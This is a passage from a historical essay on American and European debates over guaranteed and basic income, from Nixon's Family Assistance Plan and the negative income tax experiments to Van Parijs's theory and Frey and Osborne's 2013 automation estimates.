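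Hazlitt also feared that a uniform national payment would greatly increase relief in poor states and rural areas, where people would give up unpleasant jobs to live on it. Friedman pictured a low federal minimum that high-wage states such as New York and California could add to. That would work for the big cities, but a subsistence payment that is low by New York standards could still be attractive next to the wages in a poor county.

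Friedman wrote in *National Review* in March 1967 that Hazlitt's objection was merely one of "political feasibility". Coleman thinks Friedman misread Hazlitt, who also considered any guaranteed income "morally indefensible". Hazlitt believed that freedom of choice belonged to people who spent their own earnings. He wanted relief given as rent, food and clothing, distinguished sharply between the deserving and undeserving poor, and told the symposium that recipients should lose the vote until they had repaid what they received. Tobin called the voting proposal "unconscionable and so unconstitutional", and Theobald said it would mainly exclude Black Americans. Friedman granted that one could derive the proposal from liberal principles, but said that a great many people now lived partly on government money and that it was unfair to punish only "those who are feeding poorly".

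### The economists' statement and the four camps

By 1968 most of the best-known economists agreed with Tobin on the principle of an income guarantee, though not necessarily on his numbers. More than a thousand economists signed a statement that year asking Congress to adopt a national system of income guarantees and supplements. Zamora Vargas notes that support for the negative income tax ran from Keynesians such as Tobin and Paul Samuelson to George Stigler, Friedman's ally at Chicago. He attributes this breadth to economists having come to define poverty as a lack of money and to trust individuals to choose what to buy. They could then agree on the form of the payment while arguing about its size, without needing to share a view of what computers would do to jobs.

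In June 1968 Tobin, Hazlitt and Theobald all testified at hearings on income maintenance held by a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The three men represented quite different positions, which the sociologist Brian Steensland later sorted into four camps in his book *The Failed Welfare Revolution*. Coleman summarises them as follows:

- The economic-citizenship camp wanted a minimum standard of living as a legal right, on top of existing programmes. It included Theobald, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the National Welfare Rights Organization, a movement of welfare recipients.
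- The family-stability camp, which included Daniel Patrick Moynihan, wanted an income floor to strengthen families in poor minority communities.
- The laissez-faire camp of Friedman and Stigler wanted to cut bureaucracy and costs, and to replace supervision with incentives.
- The rehabilitationist camp opposed a guaranteed income because it erased the distinction between those who deserved help and those who did not. Hazlitt belonged to it, as did Ronald Reagan, then governor of California.

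Tobin does not fit neatly into any of these camps, because he shared Friedman's liking for cash and incentives but wanted larger payments and a larger role for the state. The grouping works well for the dispute about who deserved help, and Coleman uses it to show that free-market thinkers were split between the last two camps.

The grouping is less useful for identifying who based their case on automation, because it puts Theobald together with people whose arguments did not depend on his forecast and would hold even in an economy with plenty of jobs. Galbraith told a conference on city problems in 1966 that a guaranteed income was "the one prompt and effective solution for poverty". Johnnie Tillmon, a leader of the welfare rights movement, argued that Black women were owed an income after generations of exploitation as workers and mothers.

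## Nixon's plan and the income experiments, 1967 to 1982

Between 1967 and 1972 the guaranteed income went from symposium papers to a bill that passed the House of Representatives twice, and automation mattered less as an argument for it at each step. Martin Luther King Jr. still used part of Robert Theobald's argument, but President Richard Nixon proposed his plan because he thought welfare was drawing people out of jobs.

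### King and the welfare rights movement

King (1967), in *Where We Are Going*, complained that earlier programmes had tried to solve poverty "by first solving something else", such as bad housing or poor schooling. He thought it simpler to give poor people an income. He blamed unemployment on discrimination and "dislocations" in the market, and did not mention machines. But he did use the purchasing-power argument that Americans produced more than they could afford to buy, so the country had to "make the nonproducer a consumer".

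Theobald thought full employment was impossible, but King treated it as one of two acceptable answers: "We must create full employment or we must create incomes." King also wanted society to devise new kinds of useful work for people who could not get ordinary jobs. He knew the cybernation argument, but his case for a guaranteed income did not depend on it. In his "triple revolution" sermon of 1968, he named "automation and cybernation" as a revolution under way (quoted in Marketplace, *MLK's 'Great Revolution' sermon still relevant today*, 2016).

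King said the guarantee had to follow the median income, not the lowest incomes, and rise automatically as the country grew richer. He did not say what share of the median he had in mind, and the cost depends heavily on it. The median family had close to $8,000 in 1967. A guarantee of that full amount, with a 50 percent withdrawal rate, would have paid something to every family earning less than about $16,000. King cited John Kenneth Galbraith's estimate that a guaranteed income would cost $20 billion a year. James Tobin expected a guarantee of only $2,000 for a family of five to cost $14 billion, so Galbraith's sum would have paid for a guarantee well below the median.

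The National Welfare Rights Organization made a guaranteed income its main goal at its first convention in 1967. According to the magazine The Point, the organization's local groups, led by Black women in the large north-eastern cities, sought more from the existing welfare system in the meantime. They used the legal requirement that welfare bring a household up to "minimum standards" and the right to a hearing when an office withheld aid, and they won millions of dollars in extra payments. They based their claims on legal entitlement and need, so a forecast about jobs would have added little.

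### The Heineman Commission

President Johnson promised a commission on income guarantees in January 1967, though he warned that such guarantees were "almost surely beyond our means at this time". He wanted it to consider people whom economic growth, training and the other parts of his war on poverty could not reach. He appointed the members a year later, with Ben Heineman, the chairman of Northwest Industries, in charge. One of the most active members was Thomas Watson of IBM, who had also sat on the Automation Commission. Johnson asked the commission to examine welfare programmes and proposals for a minimum income, and to weigh their effects on recipients and the economy, but did not ask it to study how computers would affect employment.

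The commission's staff favoured a negative income tax for everyone. Heffernan (1974), in *The Failure of Welfare Reform*, reports that at a dinner party in June 1969, Heineman and his staff director agreed with Daniel Patrick Moynihan, by then an adviser to Nixon, to guarantee a family of four no more than $2,400. In return, the commission kept its staff support. The sum was about three-quarters of the 1964 poverty line, and prices had risen since. The Kerner Commission, which Johnson set up after the 1967 riots, had already called for a "basic allowance" to individuals and families. By the time Heineman's group published its proposal in 1969, Nixon had announced a smaller one.

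### The Family Assistance Plan

A White House paper of April 1969 gave four reasons for replacing the existing welfare system, and automation was not among them. Welfare spending was growing, with a million more recipients each year. States treated similar families very differently. The cost fell unevenly on the states. Aid to Families with Dependent Children seemed to break up families, discourage work and draw poor people into the cities.

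Nixon announced the Family Assistance Plan on 8 August and sent Congress the details three days later. The government would guarantee $500 a year for each adult in a family and $300 for each child, as Zelleke (2019), in *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan*, notes, which came to $1,600 for a family of four. The family could keep its first $720 of earnings. Above that, the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned. A family that earned y dollars, where y was more than 720, would receive

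1,600 − 0.5 × (y − 720)

until payments stopped at $3,920. A father who earned $2,000 would get $960 from the government, for a total of $2,960. These figures are close to Milton Friedman's, which guaranteed the same family $1,500 and broke even at $3,000. Most of the difference in the break-even income comes from the $720, which Nixon meant to cover the costs of going to work.

Single adults and couples without children would get nothing. Adults who could work would have to register for a job or training and accept a suitable offer, unless they were mothers of children below school age. Anyone who refused would lose their own share, but the rest of the family would keep theirs. On the scale above, a father's refusal would cut the family's payment from $1,600 to $1,100.

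Nixon (1969), in *Special Message to the Congress on Reform of the Nation's Welfare System*, promised "a basic income" to families who could not support themselves. But he rejected a guaranteed income for everyone, which he said would tax the industrious "to pay for the leisure of the lazy". In *Address to the Nation on Domestic Programs*, Nixon (1969) objected that a guaranteed income created a right without attaching any duties to it. In economic terms, his plan was a negative income tax for families with children, plus a work test.

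The work test applied only if suitable jobs were available. If Theobald had been right that work would disappear, officials would have had no jobs to offer, and the plan would have become an unconditional payment to poor families with children. Nixon did not expect this. He pointed out that the welfare rolls had grown from 5.8 million people in 1960 to over 9 million "in a time when unemployment was low", and took this as a sign that welfare paid people not to work. Heffernan explains much of the growth more simply, as welfare reaching more of the people who were already poor. No more than a quarter of the poor received aid in 1960, and nearly three-quarters did in 1971. This supports neither Nixon's theory nor Theobald's. The only automation Nixon described in his message to Congress was the use of computers to administer the plan.

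### Why the plan failed

The House passed Nixon's plan by 243 votes to 155 in April 1970. *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun* (Alberti and Brown, 2013) quotes The New York Times's report that the bill established the principle of a guaranteed minimum income for every family.

Two weeks later the plan ran into trouble in the Senate Finance Committee. Senator John Williams, a Delaware Republican, presented figures for two families of the same size in Chicago. The first earned $720. It would receive $1,600 from the plan, $1,628 from the state, $312 in food stamps, medical aid worth $789 and a housing subsidy worth $1,116, and after $37 in tax it would have $6,128. The second earned $5,560, which was $4,840 more than the first, but it would receive only a housing subsidy, pay $567 in taxes and end up with $119 less.

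Nixon's plan reduced a family's payment by only 50 cents for each extra dollar it earned, but other programmes reduced their benefits at the same time, and taxes took more. Friedman had made the same point to the House committee in November 1969. He approved of the principle but wanted a negative income tax to replace other programmes, not add to them. Nixon could not easily do that because the federal payment was lower than existing benefits in 30 states, so he required those states to make up the difference. Many of the poorest families would have lost money without these supplements. But keeping them meant that some families would gain nothing by working, unless the government reduced all the benefits more slowly and paid for a much larger programme.

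The administration took six weeks to revise the bill, but the new version satisfied nobody. Russell Long of Louisiana, the committee's chairman, said it would add 14 million people to the welfare rolls and put 35 percent of Mississippi's population on welfare. He also complained that it would sharply cut payments to unemployed fathers in 23 states, who were the welfare recipients most like Theobald's displaced workers.

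The plan also lacked enthusiastic supporters. The welfare rights organization opposed it because most of its members lived in northern cities with higher benefits, and because single mothers objected to the work test. Beulah Sanders, one of its New York leaders, told Congress she had heard that Senator Long wanted welfare recipients to do his laundry, and said, "We ain't gonna clean it!" The unions were lukewarm, and George Meany, who led the largest federation, personally opposed the bill. The Point suggests this was because government top-ups to low wages would weaken unions in bargaining with employers. Heffernan adds that liberal congressmen who backed a guarantee of $5,500 readily admitted that an income guarantee had little support even in their own constituencies.

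The plan returned in 1971 as part of a larger bill, H.R. 1, with a guarantee of $2,400 for a family of four. According to Time's *The Nixon and Mills Bill*, the liberal Ron Dellums objected that this was below the poverty level, while the chairman of the House Rules Committee warned of "a guaranteed annual income". The House passed the bill by 288 to 132. The vote on the family assistance section was much closer, with members voting 234 to 187 the same day to keep it in the bill, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 99* (1971). In August Nixon announced a new economic policy and asked Congress to put off welfare reform for a year. Congress passed a separate law requiring welfare recipients to register for work, which Time said removed the plan's main attraction for conservatives.

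The 1972 election ended the chances of Nixon's plan. Senator George McGovern, the Democratic candidate, had suggested paying $1,000 to every American, the closest any of these proposals came to a basic income. His advisers wanted to redistribute income, and in Heffernan's account automation played no part in the plan's origins. A family of four would have received $4,000, and gross payments to the whole population would have totaled about $209 billion, not far below the entire federal budget. Taxes would have taken much of this back from the better-off, but McGovern never settled on the details. Hubert Humphrey attacked the idea in the California primary, and the Republicans then did the same. Nixon avoided compromising with Senate liberals because it would have blurred his contrast with McGovern, and the liberals were unwilling to abandon their own candidate.

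Long's committee replaced family assistance with a work programme. In *Social Security Amendments of 1972* (1972), the Senate Finance Committee explained that a family headed by a father, or by a mother whose youngest child had reached school age, would get the chance to work instead of a basic income from welfare. The Senate passed the bill by 68 to 5 in October. Ball (1973) records in *Social Security Amendments of 1972* that House and Senate negotiators then dropped most of the welfare provisions but kept a national minimum income for the aged, blind and disabled. The Finance Committee expected more than five million people to receive it. Congress later added the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages. Moffitt considers the credit a kind of negative income tax, more generous than anything Friedman had imagined.

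Americans who could not be expected to work thus got an income floor, and those with low-paid jobs got a supplement. An able-bodied adult without a job, the person at the centre of the automation argument, got neither. George Akerlof made an economic case for this kind of sorting in 1978, when he showed that if the government can identify some of the needy by a visible characteristic, it can pay them more without spending more in total. This works for blindness or old age, but it works badly for people whose skills a machine has made worthless, since they look as employable as anyone else.

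### The income experiments

While Congress debated Nixon's plan, the government tested negative income taxes on families. The first trial began in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 1968. Others followed in rural areas, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver, and Canada ran one called Mincome. The researchers wanted to know how much less people would work with a guaranteed income. They randomly assigned some families to a payment plan and compared their working hours with those of similar families not on the plan.

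In February 1970, while the New Jersey experiment was still running, Donald Rumsfeld, who ran the federal anti-poverty agency, told reporters that early data showed no sign that recipients worked less, and some sign that they worked more. This helped the case for Nixon's plan but embarrassed Nixon, who had been saying that welfare made people idle.

The Seattle and Denver results look quite different. Researchers tested guarantees of $3,800, $4,800 and $5,600 for a family of four, in 1970 dollars, with withdrawal rates of 50 and 70 percent. The table uses figures that Moffitt reproduces to show the difference in yearly hours of work between families on each plan and the comparison group. It also gives each plan's break-even income.

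| Guarantee | Withdrawal rate | Break-even income | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,800 | 70% | $5,429 | −94 | −62 | −187 |
| $3,800 | 50% | $7,600 | −114 | −134 | −67 |
| $4,800 | 70% | $6,857 | −29 | −155 | −135 |
| $4,800 | 50% | $9,600 | −165 | −227 | −177 |
| $5,600 | 70% | $8,000 | −211 | −230 | −306 |
| $5,600 | 50% | $11,200 | −233 | −228 | −74 |

Every group worked less on every plan. The simple average of the reductions across the six plans is about 140 hours a year for husbands, 170 for wives and 160 for single mothers. For a husband with a full-time job of 2,000 hours, that is three and a half weeks' work, or 7 percent. Wives usually worked fewer hours to begin with, so their reduction was larger in proportion. The table's figures for individual plans are unreliable. For instance, they show husbands giving up 94 hours for a $3,800 guarantee and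 only 29 for a larger one, which is hard to believe.

A husband who earns $3 an hour for 2,000 hours makes $6,000. With a $4,800 guarantee and a 50 percent withdrawal rate, he also receives $1,800. He can now afford more time off, and each hour off costs him $1.50 instead of $3. If he cuts his work by 165 hours, as the table suggests, his earnings fall by $495 and his payment rises by about $250. The government then spends roughly $2,050 to raise the family's income by about $1,550.

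Husbands' hours fell more at a 50 percent withdrawal rate than at 70 percent for each of the three guarantees, although Friedman and Tobin had hoped that a low rate would protect the incentive to work. This was probably because the lower rate made better-paid families eligible, as Tobin's plan would have done. The results for single mothers are less consistent, partly because their comparison group already received ordinary welfare, while husbands and wives would otherwise have received essentially no payment.

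These results do not refute Friedman's original claim. He compared his plan with welfare that cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar earned, and no plan in Seattle or Denver cut them by more than 70 cents. The results are also a poor guide to the likely effects of the Family Assistance Plan of 1969, because even the smallest guarantee in the trial was close to the poverty line and more than twice the $1,600 Nixon proposed.

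### What the trials could not test

The trials measured labour supply (how much people choose to work when work is available), but the automation argument is about labour demand (how much work employers want done). A fall in demand would affect both recipients and non-recipients in the same city, so comparing the two groups can't detect it.

Suppose husbands in the comparison group average 1,800 hours of work a year and recipients average 1,660, a difference of 140. If machines then eliminate half of each group's working hours, the averages fall to 900 and 830, and the measured effect of the payments falls to 70 hours. If machines eliminate every job, both groups work zero hours. The trial would then correctly show that a guaranteed income has no effect on work, but it would not measure the loss of jobs.

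Boeing laid off tens of thousands of workers in the Seattle area around 1970, and local unemployment rose above 10 percent. The main cause was a shortage of aircraft orders, not automation. The layoffs affected families both in and outside the Seattle income trial.

Whether the lost hours reduce output also depends on the demand for labor. If employers are short of workers, 140 fewer hours means less output and lower tax receipts. But if there are more people than jobs, an unemployed person can take over the hours a recipient gives up, and output need not fall. Theobald expected this second situation when he accepted a 90 percent withdrawal rate. The trials measured the reduction in work that worried Friedman, Tobin and Hazlitt, but someone who shared Theobald's forecast could accept the results without sharing their worry.

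The number also might not hold, even for the same plan, if automation lowered wages or pushed many workers out of the middle of the income distribution. Moffitt concludes that the effects of a negative income tax on work are "variable and unstable" because they depend on how many families earn just above or below the break-even point.

The experiments also could not test King's argument about consumers. A few thousand families with extra money cannot noticeably raise sales in a large city, so a trial that size cannot show whether payments to everyone would keep factories busy. To test the job-loss premise, researchers would have to track what employers do as machines get cheaper, and whether the workers they no longer need find jobs elsewhere. To test the remedy premise, they would have to compare displaced workers who receive cash with others who receive training or a job.

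## Mass unemployment, "the end of work" and basic income, 1980 to 2010

In the early 1980s the debate moved to Western Europe, where unemployment was at its highest since the 1930s. Dutch unemployment rose from 4 percent in 1978 to 15 percent in 1984–85, according to Social Watch (1998), and in the cities it reached 20 percent. Whole branches of manufacturing closed or shrank, and young people with little schooling could not find a first job. American unemployment also passed 10 percent in 1982, but it came down within a few years, while unemployment in much of Europe stayed high.

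The usual answer to poverty and unemployment had been economic growth, which was expected to create jobs that would give most people a decent income and entitle the rest to insurance benefits (Van Parijs and Vanderborght 2018, *Basic income and the freedom to lead a good life*). By the mid-1980s many Europeans doubted that this would happen, though not all of them blamed machines. Widerquist finds that the automation argument lost much of its following in the 1980s and 1990s. Harvey (2005), in *The Right to Work and Basic Income Guarantees*, traces the new basic income movement to a loss of faith that market societies could provide decent jobs for everyone. People can lose that faith because wages are too high, spending is too low or old industries are closing. This loss of faith is a weaker belief than the job-loss premise, and a recovery can reverse it.

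### André Gorz changes his mind

In *Paths to Paradise* (1983), the French social theorist André Gorz argued that microelectronics was sharply reducing the labour that industry needed, and that people's incomes should no longer depend on the hours they worked. He proposed an income for life, conditional on 20,000 hours of work that each person could spread over a lifetime. At 2,000 hours a year, that is ten years of full-time work, or a quarter of a forty-year career. Gorz was therefore assuming that the economy could manage with about a quarter of the usual labour, the same fraction that C. H. Douglas and Keynes had named half a century earlier.

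In *Critique of Economic Reason* (1988), André Gorz defended making a guaranteed income conditional on work. He argued that a job gives people a recognised place in society and a claim on others, and that paying people without asking anything of them implies that society doesn't need them. He feared that an unconditional income would divide the population into workers and outcasts, and would give governments an excuse not to share out the available jobs.

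Gorz gave up this position in *Misères du présent, richesse du possible* (1997). He argued that production now depended on knowledge and imagination, which people develop largely outside working hours, so hours could no longer measure what anyone had contributed. He also rejected paying people for voluntary work, because volunteers who had to work for their income would be employees. He now wanted shorter hours and an unconditional income large enough to live on. P2P Foundation's *Universal Allocation* lists him among the French intellectuals who hoped that basic income would help a socially useful sector to grow alongside the market. His new argument did not depend on work being scarce, only on individual contributions being impossible to measure.

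### The Dutch partial basic income

In 1977 a small Dutch party, the Politieke Partij Radicalen, became the first party with seats in a parliament to endorse basic income. The idea had official support by May 1985, when the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government, sent the prime minister *Waarborgen voor zekerheid* ("Guarantees for Security"), its proposal for a new system of social security.

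The WRR argued that the existing system assumed a household living on one breadwinner's full-time wage. Such households were becoming less common, and the government could not guarantee full employment, so the WRR wanted a looser link between benefits and work. It also thought that the system destroyed jobs. Levies on labour, which funded most benefits, made labour-intensive goods and services more expensive, so customers bought less or turned to the informal economy. Robert Theobald had wanted to pay people because he believed jobs could not be saved, but the WRR hoped that a broader tax base would bring some of them back.

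Its main proposal was a partial basic income of about 450 guilders a month for every legal resident, with no obligation to look for work. The sum was the difference between the official minimum incomes for a couple and for a single person, so a worker who earned just enough for one could support a partner, who would bring in the other 450 guilders. But a single person's minimum was about 70 percent of a couple's, so 450 guilders covered only about 43 percent of the minimum for someone living alone. A single person without a job would still have depended on means-tested help for the rest.

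The plan had little support. Van den Bosch (1985), in *Naar nieuwe waarborgen voor sociale zekerheid*, concluded that it did not yet guarantee security, and called for thorough research into its economic and financial effects. According to Akarinohon's *Universal basic income in the Netherlands*, even the Radicalen and the trade unions that favoured basic income opposed the plan, because the payment was too low and the council also meant to abolish the minimum wage. The government never acted on it. *Clues and Leads in the Debate on Basic Income in the Netherlands* suggests that partial schemes failed largely because the public associated them with the more radical idea of "decoupling" work from income, which never won lasting political support.

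### The Charles Fourier collective and the European network

A small group of Belgian academics and trade unionists also came to basic income by thinking about the future of work. They began meeting in Louvain-la-Neuve in 1982 and called themselves the Collectif Charles Fourier, after the French utopian. The sociologist Paul-Marie Boulanger, the economist Philippe Defeyt and the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs ran it. In the group's deliberately provocative scenario, the state would abolish unemployment benefits, public pensions and the minimum wage, and pay every citizen enough each month to cover the basic needs of a person living alone.

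The scenario won a prize from the King Baudouin Foundation in November 1984, and the group published it in a special issue of *La Revue nouvelle* the following April. UCLouvain's *Allocation universelle* records that the group spent the prize money on a meeting of basic income supporters from across Europe in September 1986. The participants, many of whom had thought that almost no one else supported the idea, founded the Basic Income European Network, which became the Basic Income Earth Network in 2004. They agreed on a definition of the payment and left members free to disagree about the reasons for it. Widerquist, who joined in the late 1990s, remembers that the movement felt like a discussion group in those years.

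### Leontief's horses

Outside Europe, several well-known writers still treated the question as one about computers. Arthur (2016) notes that in Australia the Labor politician Barry Jones promoted ideas similar to Theobald's. The most eminent of these writers was Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics.

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, adapted from testimony to Congress, Leontief (1979) described a new copper smelter that had cost $450 million to build and needed fewer than fifty workers a shift. He granted that investment creates jobs, but estimated that a job that took $10,000 of capital twenty years earlier now took $20,000, and might take $50,000 in another twenty years. Shorter hours had once absorbed much of the effect on employment. The working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but was still 41.8 in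 1977.

Leontief's comparison of workers with horses is the best-known version of his argument. He developed it in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reposted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015). Contrary to what economists often say, Leontief argued that workers could not keep their jobs for long by accepting lower pay. Farmers could have kept their horses a little longer by feeding them fewer oats, but tractors kept improving and horses' feed could be cut only so far. He thought the same market forces would displace workers, except that workers can vote.

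He wanted the remaining work shared through shorter weeks, longer holidays, longer schooling and earlier retirement, but did not conclude that everyone should have a basic income. Government transfers would make up the lost pay because, he argued, if employers had to pay the same weekly wage for fewer hours, labour would become more expensive and they would replace it faster. He pointed to social security, unemployment insurance and Medicare as existing transfers of this kind, and to European schemes that paid a supplement to people on short hours.

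He illustrated the result with a prosperous Iowa farm. Fifty years earlier the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week. Now machines did most of the work, and because the family owned the machines, it lived better on shorter hours. But Conversable Economist objects that agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25–30 percent to 2–3 percent over those fifty years, so most of the family's neighbours had left farming. The farm is better evidence for Louis Kelso's case for owning the machines than for the view that adjustment is painless.

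Leontief's forecast did badly. In *The Distribution of Work and Income* (Scientific American, 1982), he wrote that unemployment was rising from each business cycle to the next. American unemployment was then about 10 percent, but for long stretches of the following decades it was 5.5 percent or lower. He soon became more cautious. In 1986, he and Duchin used a detailed model of how industries buy from one another and concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the economy adjusted smoothly. According to the blog Conversable Economist, Leontief was closer to the truth about inequality, since low-skilled workers did lose ground.

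### Nilsson, Rifkin and Hughes

AI researchers had begun to ask the same question. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and that people should welcome this, since most would rather do something other than their jobs. He gave an economic and a psychological reason why they feared it instead. His abstract does not name an income scheme, and the article ends with the problems of moving to the kind of economy AI would make possible.

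Jeremy Rifkin reached far more readers with *The End of Work* (1995). Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum three decades earlier, wrote the foreword. Rifkin argued that factories had taken in displaced farm workers and offices had taken in displaced factory workers, but that computers were now cutting jobs on farms, in factories and in offices at once, and the new knowledge industries were too small to employ everyone. He wanted a thirty-hour week and tax deductions for people who volunteered. For the permanently unemployed he proposed a "social wage", earned by training for and working in community organisations and paid for partly by a tax on high-technology goods and services. This was a guaranteed income with a work requirement, and it assumed there would be plenty of useful work outside the market. American unemployment fell from 5.6 percent in the year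 the book appeared to 4 percent in 2000.

James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association, wanted a basic income. In *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, Hughes (2003) thought that none of the 2.7 million jobs the United States had lost since 2001 were coming back. He recalled that Daniel Bell had dismissed the memorandum in 1965 because automation had reached only a few industries, and argued that productivity and joblessness were now rising together across the economy. He endorsed the entrepreneur Marshall Brain's plan to pay every adult $25,000 a year. Brain expected robots to take half of American jobs by 2055, and suggested funding the payments from a national investment fund, corporate fines, sales of public resources and the very rich. For roughly 215 million adults, the plan would have cost about $5.4 trillion a year, nearly half of national output at the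 time. Hughes also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wanted to tax robot industries and gradually lower the pension age until everyone drew a pension from birth.

Hughes blamed foreign competition as well as machines for the lost jobs. This weakens his remedy, because the American government cannot easily tax a factory that has moved abroad. Total employment passed its 2001 peak early in 2005, but manufacturing jobs did not return.

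### Van Parijs: scarce jobs as shared property

Van Parijs built a case for basic income that does not depend on any forecast. He set it out in "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" (1991) and more fully in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). By "real freedom" he meant having the means as well as the right to live as one wishes, and he thought a just society should give as much of it as possible to those who have least. He concluded that society should share out equally the value of what nobody alive created, and pay each person's share in cash, since cash favours no particular way of life.

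Land, natural resources and inherited wealth are obvious examples. Taxing inheritances and gifts would fund only a small basic income, so Van Parijs added jobs to the list to reach a larger one. In a perfectly competitive market, wages would fall until everyone who wanted a job at the going rate had one. Real employers often pay more than that, to keep trained staff or because existing workers can bargain for it. *Who Exploits Who* (2024) explains that a job then becomes an asset, because part of the salary is unearned income that the holder gets just by having the job.

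Suppose a town has ten people and six identical jobs that pay £30,000. Any of the ten would do the work for £18,000, so each job carries a bonus, or rent, of £12,000. If each person gets a tradable right to six-tenths of a job, someone who wants to work full time has to buy another four-tenths for £4,800 and ends up with £25,200. Someone who doesn't want to work sells their six-tenths for £7,200. A tax of £12,000 on each job, shared equally among all ten, produces the same incomes by giving everyone a basic income of £7,200.

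The argument applies when good jobs are scarce and only some people hold them, even if no jobs disappear. It works even with full employment, if five of ten workers have jobs at £30,000 that the other five, on £18,000, would gladly take. It fails if everyone can have an equally good job. Job losses make the fund smaller. If three of the six jobs vanished and the others paid the same, the rents would total £36,000, or £3,600 per person. With no jobs left there would be no job rents, and the whole basic income would have to come from land, machines and other inherited wealth.

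Nobody can observe the rent in a particular wage. A sewer worker on £30,000 may be earning exactly what it takes to get anyone to do the job, yet an income tax would take as much from that worker as from someone with a pleasant job at the same pay. Some critics wanted to value each type of job separately, so that unpleasant jobs would count as smaller assets. Van Parijs preferred a simple, predictable tax, which is easier to run but less faithful to his own principle.

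### The reciprocity objection

Van Parijs's title answered a remark by John Rawls, the leading liberal political philosopher of the time, that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) also traces the title to Hawaii, where officials in the early 1970s worried about hippies arriving to live on welfare. Rawls suggested counting leisure as a good. A person who chose not to work would then already have an extra eight hours of it a day, and so would have no claim to public money.

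The political theorist Stuart White based the complaint on reciprocity, arguing that people who willingly share in what a society produces owe it a reasonable contribution in return if they are able to make one. Gijs van Donselaar criticized the trade in shares. If the four people without jobs in the town above are surfers who would not work at any wage, the scheme pays each of them £7,200 to give up something they never wanted, and the workers must pay to keep jobs that nobody else wants. The social policy scholar David Piachaud later made the related point that Van Parijs had ignored the difference between people who choose not to work and people who cannot find a job. BIEN published a reply to Piachaud.

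Van Parijs answers that each person is entitled to an equal share of a gift whatever they mean to do with it, just as an heir may rent out a house she would never live in. If the tax falls only on assets that nobody alive created, the surfer takes nothing that the workers made. This argument is convincing for land but much less so for jobs, because a job produces nothing until somebody does it, and no one can say precisely how much of the result comes from the worker's effort and how much from the gift.

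Van Parijs's practical argument against a work test is stronger. In a paper for BIEN's Berlin congress in 2000, he argued that if the test obliges people to take ordinary jobs, employers will turn away or dismiss the unwilling, who then qualify for the benefit anyway. If the state creates special jobs for them, supervising reluctant workers and correcting their mistakes could cost nearly as much as prison. He concluded that a work test needs a moral justification, since it is unlikely to save money. He was willing to accept a compromise by the British economist Anthony Atkinson, a "participation income" for everyone who worked, studied, looked for a job, cared for relatives or did approved voluntary work. He expected governments to drop the condition once they saw how much it cost to catch the few who did none of these. Van Parijs still wanted people to work. BIEN's *Should surfers be ostracized?*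 summarises an article by Simon Birnbaum on Van Parijs's hope that a strong public work ethic would keep output, and so the payments, high.

If machines did nearly all the work, White's objection would be much weaker, because nobody could fairly be blamed for not doing work that did not exist. This is the strongest support that the premise of job loss can give basic income. While some work remains, though, Gorz's 20,000 hours or Leontief's shorter week would let everyone contribute.

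### Unemployment falls

Dutch unemployment fell sharply after 1987 and was below 4 percent by the end of the century. Much of the new employment was part-time, which looked more like the work-sharing that Gorz and Leontief recommended than the end of work. Irish unemployment fell from about 17 percent in 1987 to about 4 percent in 2000, when the French rate was still about 9 percent. Employers in all these countries were buying the same computers, so machines alone cannot explain why some economies recovered and others did not.

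The fall badly weakened the argument that basic income was the only realistic answer to permanent mass unemployment. Harvey instead proposed a right to work, which a government could secure by creating jobs itself. In *Full Employment, Unconditional Basic Income and the Keynesian Critique of Rentier Capitalism*, the philosopher Thomas also prefers the state as employer of last resort to Van Parijs's scheme.

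By 2000 Van Parijs was presenting basic income largely as a way to get people into paid work. Because the payments continue when someone starts work, more people could afford to take badly paid or insecure jobs, and employers could create more of them. Some of these jobs would be dead ends, but because the payments have no work test, people could refuse those and accept the ones that taught them something. Van Parijs trusted them to tell the difference better than officials could. This argument assumes there are low-paid jobs for people to take, which is close to the opposite of Rifkin's forecast.

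Van Parijs also looked for small steps towards a basic income. In January 2000 the Dutch parliament approved a tax reform with an individual credit of about €140 a month for families with at least one worker, and he hoped that governments would gradually raise it and extend it to everyone. The credit was less than the 450 guilders (about €204) that the council had proposed fifteen years earlier, and households without a worker got nothing.

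## Job-loss forecasts and the campaign for basic income, 2013 to 2020

Automation returned to the centre of the basic income debate after the financial crisis of 2008, when American employment took years to recover. Unemployment was still 7.2 percent in September 2013 (Groshen 2013, *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release*). That month two Oxford researchers, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk from computers, a figure that advocates of basic income quoted for the rest of the decade.

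### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, used O\*NET, a database in which the US Labor Department describes what workers in each occupation do. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the entries for the 70 occupations they felt surest about classifying. They marked an occupation 1 if existing equipment, given enough data, could do every task in it, and 0 if not.

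A computer program then extended these judgments to all 702 occupations in the study. Frey and Osborne believed that computers would struggle for another decade or two with handling objects in cluttered places, with creative work and with social skills. They picked nine O\*NET ratings that measured these things, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The program, a classifier, learned which ratings went with the 1s and which with the 0s. It gave each occupation a score f and converted that into a probability:

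P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means a 50 percent probability of automation, and a score of about 0.85 means 70 percent. Frey and Osborne called occupations above 70 percent high-risk. These occupations employed 47 percent of the workforce in 2010, while medium-risk occupations employed 19 percent and low-risk ones 33 percent.

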